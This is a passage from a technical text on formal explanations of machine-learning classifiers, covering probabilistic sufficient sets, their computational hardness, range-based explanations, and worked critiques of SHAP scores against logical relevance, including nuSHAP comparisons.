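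Accepting a small chance of error can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first feature is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth one, and the model outputs yes if the total is at least 1,250. For an input that has all the features, every smallest sufficient set contains the first feature and 250 others. The first feature alone has a precision of at least 0.999999, because if the other 999 are set by tossing coins, about 500 of them will be present, and a yes requires only 250.

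The 250 extra features protect against a case that almost never happens when the features vary independently, but real features often vary together. If a missing document sets several hundred of them to zero at once, the short explanation will fail much more often than once in a million times.

Probabilistic explanations also bring back a weakness for which proponents of formal methods criticise Anchors. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) object that a heuristic explanation may fit both an approved and a declined loan application, in which case it gives no insight into why the bank declined one of them. Any probabilistic explanation with a precision below 1 has the same defect, including those they compute. They accept it because exact explanations are often too long to be practical. Since both approaches tolerate exceptions, the remaining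 disagreement with Anchors is about how the program measures their frequency, over which inputs, and whether the rule contains features it doesn't need.

### Why shorter explanations are harder to find

Fixing another feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, but it can lower the precision of a probabilistic explanation. In the earlier example of a loan applicant with debts and a guarantor, fixing the debts lowers the precision from 75% to 50%, and one pass of deletion returns a set that isn't minimal. Extra passes don't solve the problem. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three yes-or-no features, in which the tree outputs no when exactly two are present and yes otherwise. The instance has all three features, and the threshold is 5/8.

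| Features fixed | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| any one | 1/2 |
| any two | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

Removing any single feature from the full set of three lowers the precision below the threshold, so deletion stops at once and returns all three, even though the smallest explanation contains no features.

A program may have to examine all of a set's subsets to be certain that the set is minimal. Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a minimal probabilistic explanation of a decision tree. Simple deletion can find a minimal exact explanation of a decision tree in polynomial time. Finding a smallest probabilistic explanation is also hard for trees, whatever fixed threshold the user chooses.

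The next table combines these results with others that Subercaseaux and colleagues summarise. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under standard assumptions.

| Model | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest set with precision τ | Approximating its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | hard | polynomial time if τ may shift slightly |
| Decision tree | hard (NP) | hard | hard |
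| Neural network | hard (second level of the polynomial hierarchy) | hard (NP with a counting oracle) | hard |

For neural networks, finding the smallest probabilistic explanation is harder in theory than finding the smallest exact one, because a program that checks a proposed set has to count the exceptions, not just check whether any exist.

Approximation doesn't help in the worst case. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that, for trees with n features and a small number ε, it is hard even to tell two kinds of tree apart. In the first, some set of at most n^ε features has a precision of 1 − ε. In the second, every set with fewer than n − n^ε features has a precision below ε. The result is asymptotic, but as an illustration, with 10,000 features and ε = 0.25, some set of at most ten features would give a precision of 0.75 in the first kind of tree,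 while reaching even 0.25 in the second would require at least 9,990.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that small explanations are also hard to find when they only have to hold over a sample. For neural networks and tree ensembles, no polynomial-time algorithm can stay within a guaranteed factor of the smallest size unless P = NP, even if the sample is a single reference input whose values replace those of the free features. In that case, checking a proposed set of features takes one run of the model, so the difficulty comes from the number of sets to try.

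These are all worst-case results. Arenas and colleagues also identified kinds of decision tree for which the problem is tractable. For example, a program can find a minimal probabilistic explanation in polynomial time if the tree is monotone, meaning that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never switches the prediction from yes to no. Their experiments suggest that solvers can also handle practical instances of the general problem for trees.

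#### Linear models

Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient method for linear models by allowing a small error in the precision threshold. They argue that a bank customer who asks for an explanation with 95% precision would accept 94.9997% to avoid extra features.

Like the exact method for linear models, their program scores each feature by how much changing it would weaken the prediction. If all inputs are equally likely, the k features with the highest scores form the best set of that size. In one of their examples, the model has weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and predicts yes at 5 points or more. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) gets 6 points. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1, so the program adds the first feature to the explanation, then the third, then the fourth. The precision rises from 1/4 with no features to 1/2, 7/8 and 1.

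Computing the precision exactly is hard even for a linear model, so the program estimates it from random inputs. The estimate is unreliable only if the true precision is very close to the threshold. To make this unlikely, the program picks the threshold at random from a narrow interval around τ. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shift in the threshold. A bank that must not overstate the precision can aim slightly above τ, but the explanation may then be longer.

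The shortest exact explanation of a linear model's output is harder to find if the model may decline to classify an input. The score of a declined input lies between two thresholds, and the explanation must keep it there. A feature that stops the score from rising may do little to stop it from falling, so a single sorted list of features no longer gives the answer. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* uses integer programming for this case. Each feature gets a variable that is 1 if the explanation includes it and 0 otherwise, and the solver minimises the sum of these variables while keeping the highest and lowest possible scores between the thresholds.

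### Settling for locally minimal explanations

A practical compromise is to accept a *locally minimal* set, in which removing any *single* feature would take the precision below the threshold. The three-feature tree shows that such a set can be far too large, but this seems rare. In earlier experiments on decision trees, 99.8% of the locally minimal explanations were also minimal.

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) develops this approach for random forests and binarized neural networks. The program can start from a minimal sufficient set that a solver has already proved correct. It then tries dropping features one at a time, starting with the least important, and estimates the precision of the remaining set after each removal.

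For thresholds up to about 0.97, it estimates the precision by sampling. To be within ε of the true value with a risk of at most γ, it needs

N ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2ε²)

random inputs. For an error of 0.01 and a risk of 5%, that is 18,445 inputs, however large the model is. Since the program makes one estimate per feature, it divides the permitted risk among them, which increases the number somewhat. For a threshold of 0.99, where an error of 0.01 would make the estimate useless, Izza and colleagues use approximate model counting instead.

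The table shows averages for some of the paper's random forests, with a threshold of 0.95. The last column gives the number of relevant features, those that occur in at least one minimal sufficient set.

| Data set | Features in the data | Minimal sufficient set | Locally minimal set | Its precision | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.97 | 6.0 |
| lending | 9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
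| recidivism | 15 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 0.97 | 15.0 |
| compas | 11 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 0.97 | 10.0 |
| german | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.97 | 21.0 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 0.96 | 33.0 |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 9.0 |

The last three percentage points of precision add about nine features to the explanation on *german*, and the last four add nearly nineteen on *ionosphere*. These forests resemble the linear model with 1,000 features, because many small influences largely cancel out when the features vary at random but have to be fixed to exclude the worst case. *Parity5+5* is more like the pit viper. In a parity problem, the class depends on whether a count is odd or even, so changing any feature that counts reverses the class, and nearly all of those features have to stay in the explanation.

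The explanations for *german* are now almost as short as the 2019 anchors, which averaged 2.2 features. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that most of the extra length of sufficient sets comes from requiring the final few percent of precision. The precision in the table weights every input equally, so it could be higher or lower for real applicants.

Izza and colleagues compared these sets with the smallest possible ones on decision trees, for which an exact method was available. With a threshold of 0.9, their average lengths differed by at most 0.2 features on all eight data sets.

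The results for binarized networks were also good, but took much longer to compute. Each network distinguishes two handwritten digits. At the threshold used, 0.99, shortening an explanation took far more computing time than finding a correct one. For 0 and 8, finding the sufficient set took half a second and shortening it took almost six minutes, with 11 of 100 attempts running out of time. The average explanation shrank from 28.8 pixels to 10.1. For 2 and 6, shortening took 28 seconds and reduced the average only from 18.6 pixels to 12.0.

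### Ranges instead of single values

An explanation can also become more useful without getting shorter. Ignatiev and colleagues' sufficient set for the pit viper includes the condition "legs = 0". The model tests only whether an animal has six legs, so the prediction would stay the same with two, four, five or eight. The condition "any number of legs except six" is just as correct and covers five of the six recorded values instead of one. It also prevents a misreading, since the original condition might lead a reader to think that the model tests for animals without legs.

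*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) defines an *inflated* explanation as a minimal sufficient set X with a set of values Eⱼ for each of its features, such that

∀x ∈ F: (xⱼ ∈ Eⱼ for all j ∈ X) → κ(x) = κ(v).

Each range Eⱼ contains the instance's own value and is as large as possible. If a range grows to include the feature's whole domain, the feature drops out of the explanation, so deleting a feature is the extreme case of widening its range.

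For a numeric feature such as age, the earlier method widens the range step by step and checks after each step that the prediction still holds. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) replaces these steps with two searches by an optimisation solver. The first finds the lowest value above the instance's own at which the prediction can change, and the range stops just below it. The second finds the lower limit in the same way. If no value in one direction changes the prediction, the range extends to the end of the domain in that direction.

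The ranges have to be valid together. Suppose a bank scores income and savings on a scale from 0 to 10 and grants a loan if the total is at least 10. An applicant has 8 for income and 7 for savings. With savings held at 7, income can fall to 3, and with income held at 8, savings can fall to 2. But an applicant with 3 for income and 2 for savings gets no loan. After widening one feature, the program must therefore allow for its whole new range when it widens the next one. If it first widens income down to 3, savings can't fall below 7.

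| Method | Explanation | Share of all inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Widen income first | income ≥ 3, savings ≥ 7 | 21% |
| Widen savings first | income ≥ 8, savings ≥ 2 | 16% |
| Choose both limits together | income ≥ 5, savings ≥ 5 | 25% |

No range in the table can grow unless the other one shrinks, so all three explanations meet the definition of maximal. The last is the *most general* explanation because it covers the largest share of the input space. Widening one feature after the other, in either order, produces a correct but less general explanation. Finding the most general one requires a search over combinations, as it does for smallest sufficient sets.

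### Showing one explanation out of many

The simplest way to keep an explanation short is to show one minimal sufficient set and leave out the others. Every statement in it is then true, but a reader can easily draw a false conclusion from what is missing. On *german*, one minimal set for the random forest contains 12.3 features on average, while all 21 are relevant. A locally minimal explanation shows about three of them. (On *lending*, the average number of relevant features is lower than the size of one set. That is impossible for any single instance, so the two averages probably come from different instances.)

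An explanation can leave out a feature that the model uses. If a minimal sufficient set for a refused loan doesn't mention sex, the listed facts were enough for the refusal, but sex may still occur in another minimal set. An auditor who wants to know whether sex is relevant has to query the solver about it directly.

A tool that shows only one set also needs a way to choose it. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) proposes using coverage, the set of permitted inputs to which an explanation applies. The method treats explanations with the same coverage as equivalent and keeps only one of them. Suppose the background knowledge includes the constraint that the husbands in a data set are exactly the married men. Then "husband" and "married and male" apply to the same people, so showing both seems unnecessary.

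Either explanation is enough for a reader who only wants to know when the prediction holds, but an auditor looking for sex discrimination needs the second, because only that one mentions sex. An explanation can have the right coverage and still omit the feature the reader cares about.

### What length costs the reader

Researchers in formal explanation usually say they look for short explanations because human attention is limited. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller for the view that more than nine features are probably too many. The average minimal set on *german* in 2019 had 9.0 features, which is at that limit. But Miller wrote about how much information people can process at once, and a reader can go through a printed list of conditions one by one without memorising it.

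Experiments with explanations found milder effects of length. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports that people spent more time on longer explanations and were less satisfied with them, and that their accuracy tended to fall slightly with length. In six experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) found that greater length added around 10 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while introducing new concepts added around 20. Shortening a rule by inventing a name for a combination of conditions may therefore make it slower to use.

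People don't always prefer the shorter version either. In *Explainable agency* (2024), participants compared a more abstract and a more complex version of 18 explanations. For ten of them, they rated the complex version significantly higher on all five questions. Ratings are a weak measure, though, since people may like an explanation without understanding it.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a clinical study, measured how long participants took to decide on a case with help from an AI system. They averaged 36.0 seconds without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and image explanations combined. Whether the explanation was correct had no significant effect on the time. If readers don't slow down over a wrong explanation, they are unlikely to become suspicious of a short wrong rule, and the seven seconds they save may not justify the loss of accuracy.

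In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) review 362 publications on evaluating explanations and list brevity and fidelity to the model as separate goals. They regard tests with people as the gold standard for whether an explanation helps its users, but not for whether it is true. People who see a surprising explanation can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. A formal check can settle this, but it can't show whether anyone understands the result.

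Researchers have begun to use logic-based explanations in such tests. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) describes an online experiment in which participants learned from examples with symbolic explanations and then took a test. One group saw the full explanations, a second saw them with irrelevant details removed, a third with details grouped together, and a fourth with both changes. This comes close to testing refinement on people, but it compares different presentations of symbolic explanations rather than a proved explanation of a trained classifier with a heuristic one.

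None of these studies compared minimal sufficient sets with anchors or LIME's lists in tests with people. Ribeiro and colleagues' study with 26 students compared only the two heuristic methods. It is therefore unknown whether a reader with a correct nine-feature rule would predict a model's behaviour better than a reader with a two-feature rule that sometimes fails. The longer rule would be wrong less often, but it would apply to fewer cases.

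## Testing SHAP scores against logical relevance

A rule either includes a feature or leaves it out, whereas SHAP gives each feature a numerical score. To test SHAP in 2020, Ignatiev first had to convert these scores into a set of features, so his results depended partly on the conversion. Later critics checked the scores directly, testing whether irrelevant features, which occur in no minimal sufficient set, have a score of zero and whether relevant features have a nonzero score.

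### The game behind the scores

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The game assigns a worth w(S) to every set S of players. Imagine that the players join one at a time, and that each receives the amount by which the worth rises or falls when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of joining. With m players, player i gets

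φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · ( w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) ),

summed over all sets S that do not contain i. The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S join before i.

In SHAP, the players are the features. The worth of a set is the model's average output when the features in the set keep the instance's values and the others vary:

w(S) = E[ f(x) | xⱼ = vⱼ for all j ∈ S ].

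Researchers had explained models with Shapley values since 2001, and Lundberg and Lee's software made the method popular. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) gives the equation that describes what the scores divide up:

Σ φᵢ = f(v) − E[f(x)].

Here f(v) is the output for the instance. The average output E[f(x)] depends on the distribution of inputs. In the examples below, all combinations of feature values are equally likely unless stated otherwise.

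### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Létoffé and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has two features, each either 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 when feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 when feature 2 is 1. In the instance being explained, both features are 1, so the output is 1.

Feature 1 alone guarantees this output, and changing it would raise the output to 3/2. It is the only minimal sufficient set. Feature 2 is irrelevant, because changing it has no effect while feature 1 stays at 1.

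To compute the SHAP scores, we need the average output for each set of fixed features. With nothing fixed, it is (−1/2 + 3/2 + 1 + 1)/4, or 3/4. With feature 1 fixed it is 1, with feature 2 fixed it is (3/2 + 1)/2, or 5/4, and with both fixed it is 1. There are two orders in which the features can join:

- If feature 1 joins first, it raises the average from 3/4 to 1, and feature 2 then adds nothing.
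- If feature 2 joins first, it raises the average from 3/4 to 5/4, and feature 1 then lowers it to 1.

Feature 1 therefore contributes 1/4 in one order and −1/4 in the other, so its score is 0. Feature 2 contributes 1/2 and 0, so its score is 1/4. The scores correctly add up to the output, 1, minus the average, 3/4. But feature 2 gets all the credit even though it makes no difference to the output for this instance.

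Suppose the two features are independent and feature 2 has the value 1 with probability q. Feature 1's score is then proportional to 1 − 2q, and feature 2's to 2 − 2q, with the same positive factor. Feature 1's score is zero only if q is exactly 1/2, but the ranking is wrong whenever q is below 3/4, because feature 2 then has the larger score in absolute terms.

This flaw is in the exact definition, and the software adds approximation errors. The formula for a single feature runs over every set of the other features, or 524,288 sets for a model with 20 features, and each set requires an average over many inputs. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for some kinds of model, including certain logical circuits, but for most models SHAP has to estimate. In the paper on XAI myths, Marques-Silva reports that SHAP never really reproduces the exact values. Better estimation would fix these errors, but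 in the two-feature example it would only bring the scores closer to the exact values of 0 and 1/4.

### How far the problem extends

In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) generalises the example by replacing the outputs −1/2 and 3/2 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. For any nonzero α, feature 1 still determines the output of the instance and still scores 0, while feature 2 scores α. An irrelevant feature can therefore have an arbitrarily large score.

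*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extended the criticism to classifiers with more than two classes. Such examples are weak when the classes are only names, because SHAP averages the class numbers, so the scores depend on which numbers are chosen. In one of Marques-Silva's decision trees, the classes are 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the first feature alone guarantees the prediction. The three features score 0, 0.083 and −0.5. If we rename classes 4 and 7 as 2 and 3, the tree still separates the same inputs, but the scores change to 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222, and the first feature now ranks highest. A sensible user would avoid this by explaining the model's probability for one class instead of the class number.

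That precaution doesn't rescue the scores in general, because the problem also occurs when the only outputs are 0 and 1. One of Marques-Silva's examples has four yes-or-no features. Its table of outputs amounts to the rule that the output is 1 if

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬x₄).

For the input (0, 0, 1, 1), the output is 0. The minimal sufficient sets of features are {1, 2} and {2, 4}, so only feature 3 is irrelevant. The exact SHAP scores for features 1 to 4 are −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0. Feature 3 therefore has a nonzero score despite being irrelevant, while feature 4 is relevant but scores 0, because fixing it raises the average output in some orders of fixing the features and lowers it by the same amount in others.

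SHAP scores can also fail on smooth models. For a model with a continuous output, the logical test treats two outputs as the same if they differ by at most a tolerance δ. Létoffé and colleagues construct a function of two numbers between 0 and 2 that is *Lipschitz-continuous*, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Researchers often treat this property as a sign of robustness. For the instance (1, 1), holding the first number at 1 guarantees an output of 1. With the function's parameter set to 1/4, the exact scores are again 0 and 1/4. They add that the same failures can occur in models that are differentiable any number of times.

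Marques-Silva reports how often the scores go wrong across all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. Each function has 16 possible instances, and the last column gives the number of cases as a share of all 1,048,576 instances.

| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Cases relative to instances |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than zero | 99.67% | 74.5% |
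| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has a score while a relevant one has none | 3.96% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The failure in the two-feature example, where an irrelevant feature ranks first, is the rarest. The count also weights every function equally, though most are arbitrary tables that a training program would be unlikely to produce. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore also examined two published decision trees, one from a research paper and one from a textbook. They looked for instances where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, and describe the share of such instances as not negligible. Two trees are too few to estimate a failure rate for trained models in general.

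### What SHAP measures instead

Suppose a bank grants a loan to anyone who has collateral or a guarantor, and an applicant has a guarantor but no collateral. The guarantor is enough to secure the loan, so the lack of collateral is logically irrelevant. Coding a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0 gives exact SHAP scores of 3/8 for the guarantor and −1/8 for the lack of collateral. The second score is counted as a failure in the first row of the table, even though it correctly reflects that applicants without collateral are less likely to get a loan from this bank.

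SHAP divides the difference between one output and the average output among the features, whereas a sufficient set contains the features that guarantee the output, so a feature can matter for one and not the other. The pit viper is a more extreme example. The model's score for "reptile" comes from a single tree, which tests only for venom. If half of all animals are venomous, SHAP gives venom a score of about 0.037 for that output and every other feature zero. This correctly accounts for the reptile score, but it doesn't explain why the model predicts "reptile" rather than "bird", which depends on the feathers.

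Relevance is also the critics' own standard. Huang and Marques-Silva try to support it with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a model's prediction. They prove that an adversarial example that changes as few features as possible never changes an irrelevant one. But the smallest sets of changes that alter a prediction are contrastive explanations, and a feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in one of them. The proof makes relevance easier to grasp, but it is not independent evidence for the standard because it restates it.

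The two-feature example still counts against SHAP scores, because it doesn't depend on the standard. Changing feature 1 alters the output for the instance and changing feature 2 does not, yet a reader of the scores would conclude the opposite. Early advocates of Shapley values made claims that encourage this reading. Marques-Silva quotes a 2010 paper's claim that the method's properties ensure that "any effect the features might have" on the output will appear in the contributions. One of those properties is that a feature without any influence gets a score of zero. SHAP satisfies it even here, since feature 2 does influence the output when feature 1 is 0. But a feature with a score of zero can still have influence.

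A 2025 paper by He and Shaposhnik, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, acknowledges studies of SHAP's limitations but defends its use by pointing to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and to discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply, correctly, that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Whether a particular study needs reassessment depends on how it interprets the scores. The criticism undermines a claim that a feature was unimportant because its score was near zero, but not a claim that a feature moved an output away from the average.

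### Changing the game

The critics do not object to Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, keep it and change the worth of a set. An earlier compromise made the worth of a set the probability that the prediction stays the same when the set is fixed, which is the set's precision. The later proposal is stricter:

w(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient set, and w(S) = 0 otherwise.

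The table applies all three games to the two-feature example.

| | SHAP: average output | Compromise: precision | Corrected: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth with nothing fixed | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Worth with feature 1 fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worth with feature 2 fixed | 5/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Worth with both fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of feature 1** | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Score of feature 2** | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

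The compromise no longer depends on the numbers that represent the classes, which is enough for this example, but it cannot help with a classifier whose outputs are 0 and 1. If the prediction is 1, the precision of a set equals the average output, so the game is the same as SHAP's. If it is 0, the precision is one minus the average output, which only reverses the signs of the scores. The lack of collateral would still get a score of −1/8.

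In the corrected game, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so a feature contributes either 0 or 1 when it joins a set, and its contributions cannot cancel out. A relevant feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set and contributes 1 when it joins the other members of that set, so its score is above zero. Conversely, a feature with a score above zero contributes 1 when it joins some set S. The enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient set, which must include the feature because S was not sufficient, so the feature is relevant.

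The corrected game works like a vote in which each set of features either wins or loses, and political scientists use Shapley values to measure power in such votes. When features are added one at a time, in any order, exactly one of them makes the set sufficient. A feature's score is the share of orders in which it does so, so the scores add up to 1. For the pit viper, each of the five features that every sufficient set needs gets 4/21, or about 0.19. Tail and venom get 1/42 each, because a sufficient set needs only one of the two.

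The correction also discards information that SHAP provides. Corrected scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against the prediction. They always add up to 1, so their total does not show whether the prediction was confident or borderline. They are also based on sufficient sets, which must guarantee the prediction without exception. If a prediction has only one minimal sufficient set, with 250 features, each of them scores 1/250, even if a few of them determine the outcome for nearly all inputs.

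### nuSHAP and its comparison with SHAP

Corrected scores are hard to compute, because finding the worth of a set means testing whether it is sufficient. Nobody has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm for the exact scores. Marques-Silva and colleagues wrote a program called nuSHAP, which estimates them with a sampling algorithm from 2009. The algorithm comes with a guarantee for each score,

P( |estimate − true score| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α,

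and they set ε to 0.0015 and α to 0.015. Even so, the estimate requires a very large number of sufficiency tests, which would take too long with a solver on a complex model. nuSHAP therefore tests sufficiency only over a sample of inputs, so its scores are correct relative to that sample.

In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven data sets and five types of model. They recorded the inputs SHAP generated and gave them to nuSHAP. They explained 50 test instances from each tabular data set and 20 MNIST images of handwritten digits, then compared the two programs' feature rankings.

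Their measure is *rank-biased overlap*. It compares the top feature of each ranking, then the top two, and so on up to the top five, and computes the share of features in common each time. With their settings, each step counts half as much as the one before. An overlap of 1 means that the top five features are the same and in the same order, and 0 means that the two top fives share no features. They ranked SHAP's features once by signed scores and once by absolute values. Absolute values give the fairer comparison, since nuSHAP's scores have no sign. The table gives averages, with sample sizes from Marques-Silva's 2026 account.

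| Data set | Model | Inputs in the sample | Overlap, signed scores | Overlap, absolute scores | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | logistic regression | 68,046 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | logistic regression | 64 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris | decision tree | 955 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 64 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
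| connect_4 | nearest neighbours | 9,203 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 13,654 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf | nearest neighbours | 36,460 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 3,930 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 2,961 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | boosted trees | 2,757 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | convolutional network | 2,930 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

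Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two programs. This holds for MNIST and *coil2000*, but not for *iris* or *mux6*. With few features, some overlap would occur by chance. Two random rankings would have an average overlap of roughly 0.45 for the four features in *iris* and about 0.3 for the six in *mux6*, but the observed averages are well above that. Overlap also varied widely between instances of the same data set, ranging from 0.08 to 0.96 for SHAP's signed ranking on *adult*.

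The results for the first four data sets are the most informative because Létoffé and colleagues computed those SHAP scores by summing over all sets of features instead of sampling them, so most of the disagreement should come from the definitions. On *corral* and *mux6*, six yes-or-no features allow only 64 inputs, and the sample contained practically all of them, so nuSHAP's test was almost as strict as a solver's. Under these favourable conditions, the rankings overlapped by 0.50 and 0.69, which suggests that the two definitions agree on the leading features often but far from always.

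On MNIST, nuSHAP's ranking is doubtful. A sample of 2,930 images covers a tiny part of the input space for 784 pixels, and a set of pixels passes the test if no sampled image with a different prediction happens to match it. The corrected scores of the 784 pixels add up to 1, so the average score is about 0.0013. This is below the guarantee's allowed error of 0.0015, so nuSHAP cannot reliably rank pixels with scores near the average. An overlap of zero between two such rankings doesn't show which is wrong.

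nuSHAP was faster on six of the eleven data sets, including the four slowest for SHAP. The comparison favours nuSHAP somewhat, because it received a sample that SHAP had already generated.

### Counting minimal sufficient sets

*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* scores features by relevance more directly. A feature's score is the share of an instance's minimal sufficient sets that contain it, so an irrelevant feature again gets 0 and a feature in every set gets 1. For the pit viper, tail and venom score 1/2 each, and the other five relevant features score 1. These scores are easier to interpret than Shapley values, but they don't add up to a fixed total, and calculating them exactly requires listing all the minimal sufficient sets, of which there can be many thousands.

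The count can also rank features oddly. In the earlier loan example with three minor merits, collateral alone is enough, and so is the job with any one merit. The table gives the exact scores from all three methods for the applicant who has collateral, the job and all three merits.

| Feature | SHAP | Corrected Shapley value | Share of minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | 0.134 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
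| Job | 0.119 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Each minor merit | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The count ranks collateral equal to a minor merit and well below the job, because the job has three interchangeable partners and each produces another minimal set. The corrected Shapley value does not rank collateral this low, because collateral decides the outcome in more than half of all orders. SHAP gives the same ranking as the corrected value here, but with a much smaller gap between collateral and the job. Logical relevance therefore does not determine how to rank the relevant features, and two methods that are consistent with it can disagree more with each other than one of them does with SHAP.

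### A critique that does not depend on relevance

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers tasks for which people use scores, such as determining whether a small increase in a feature would raise the model's output for a given instance. Its theorems, which rest on four premises, show that a large class of scoring methods can fail completely at such tasks.

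The scores are *complete*, meaning they add up to the difference between the output for the instance and the average output. They are also *linear*, so if a model is a sum of terms with one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own term. SHAP meets both conditions. Third, the possible models include functions, such as neural networks, that can behave one way near the instance and quite differently elsewhere. Finally, the user must infer the model's behaviour near the instance from the scores, without querying the model further.

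A model with a single feature is enough to show why these premises cause problems. Suppose applicants' savings fall into five equally likely bands, and the applicant in question is in the third. The table gives the outputs of two possible models.

| Savings band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Model B | 10 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

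Both models give the applicant 50 points, and both have an average of 40. Since there is only one feature, its score must be 10 in both models, by completeness. But moving up one band adds 10 points in model A and removes 10 in model B. Because the score is the same, the user can't tell from it which model is in use. By linearity, the argument extends to sums of many such terms, one for each feature.

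The general conclusion is that, in the worst case over all models that meet the third premise, a test based on the scores does no better than random guessing. Its chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and its chance of ruling out one that is absent add up to at most 1, a total that guessing also achieves.

The theorems allow SHAP to succeed on some models, as the third premise shows. If the model is known to be linear, a feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. A user who knows that difference can recover the weight, unless the difference is zero. The corrected scores fall outside the theorems as stated, because they add up to 1 rather than to the difference in outputs. They still cannot show whether an increase in savings would help, because they have no sign.

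Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested explanations on tasks of this kind. They trained a program on the information a participant in a user study would see, including the explanation, and measured how often it correctly answered a question about the model. If a trained program cannot extract the answer from an explanation, people are unlikely to do so. They studied three uses: predicting the model's output, finding faults in the model, and answering counterfactual questions about how changing the input would affect the output. For the counterfactual questions, LIME's explanations helped both the program and human participants more than SHAP's did.

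A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is twice the applicant's income, the average income is 5, and this applicant has an income of 4. SHAP gives income a score of 2 × (4 − 5), or −2, because the applicant's output is below average. LIME, if it leaves income as a number, finds a slope of +2, which correctly indicates that a higher income would raise the output. LIME's advantage is less clear with its default quartiles, because the weight then describes membership of a quartile instead of a slope. To find the effect of one particular change, a user of either tool can more simply make the change and run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend.

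## How far the tests reach on neural networks

In a linear model, one slope per feature describes how the output responds to any change. In a neural network, the slopes differ from input to input, but a program can still compute one for each pixel of a single image. A *saliency map* displays these slopes, with the steepest shown brightest. Many variants alter the calculation to get a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative signals on their way back from the output to the pixels. The maps are often persuasive because the bright areas trace the predicted object.

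### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

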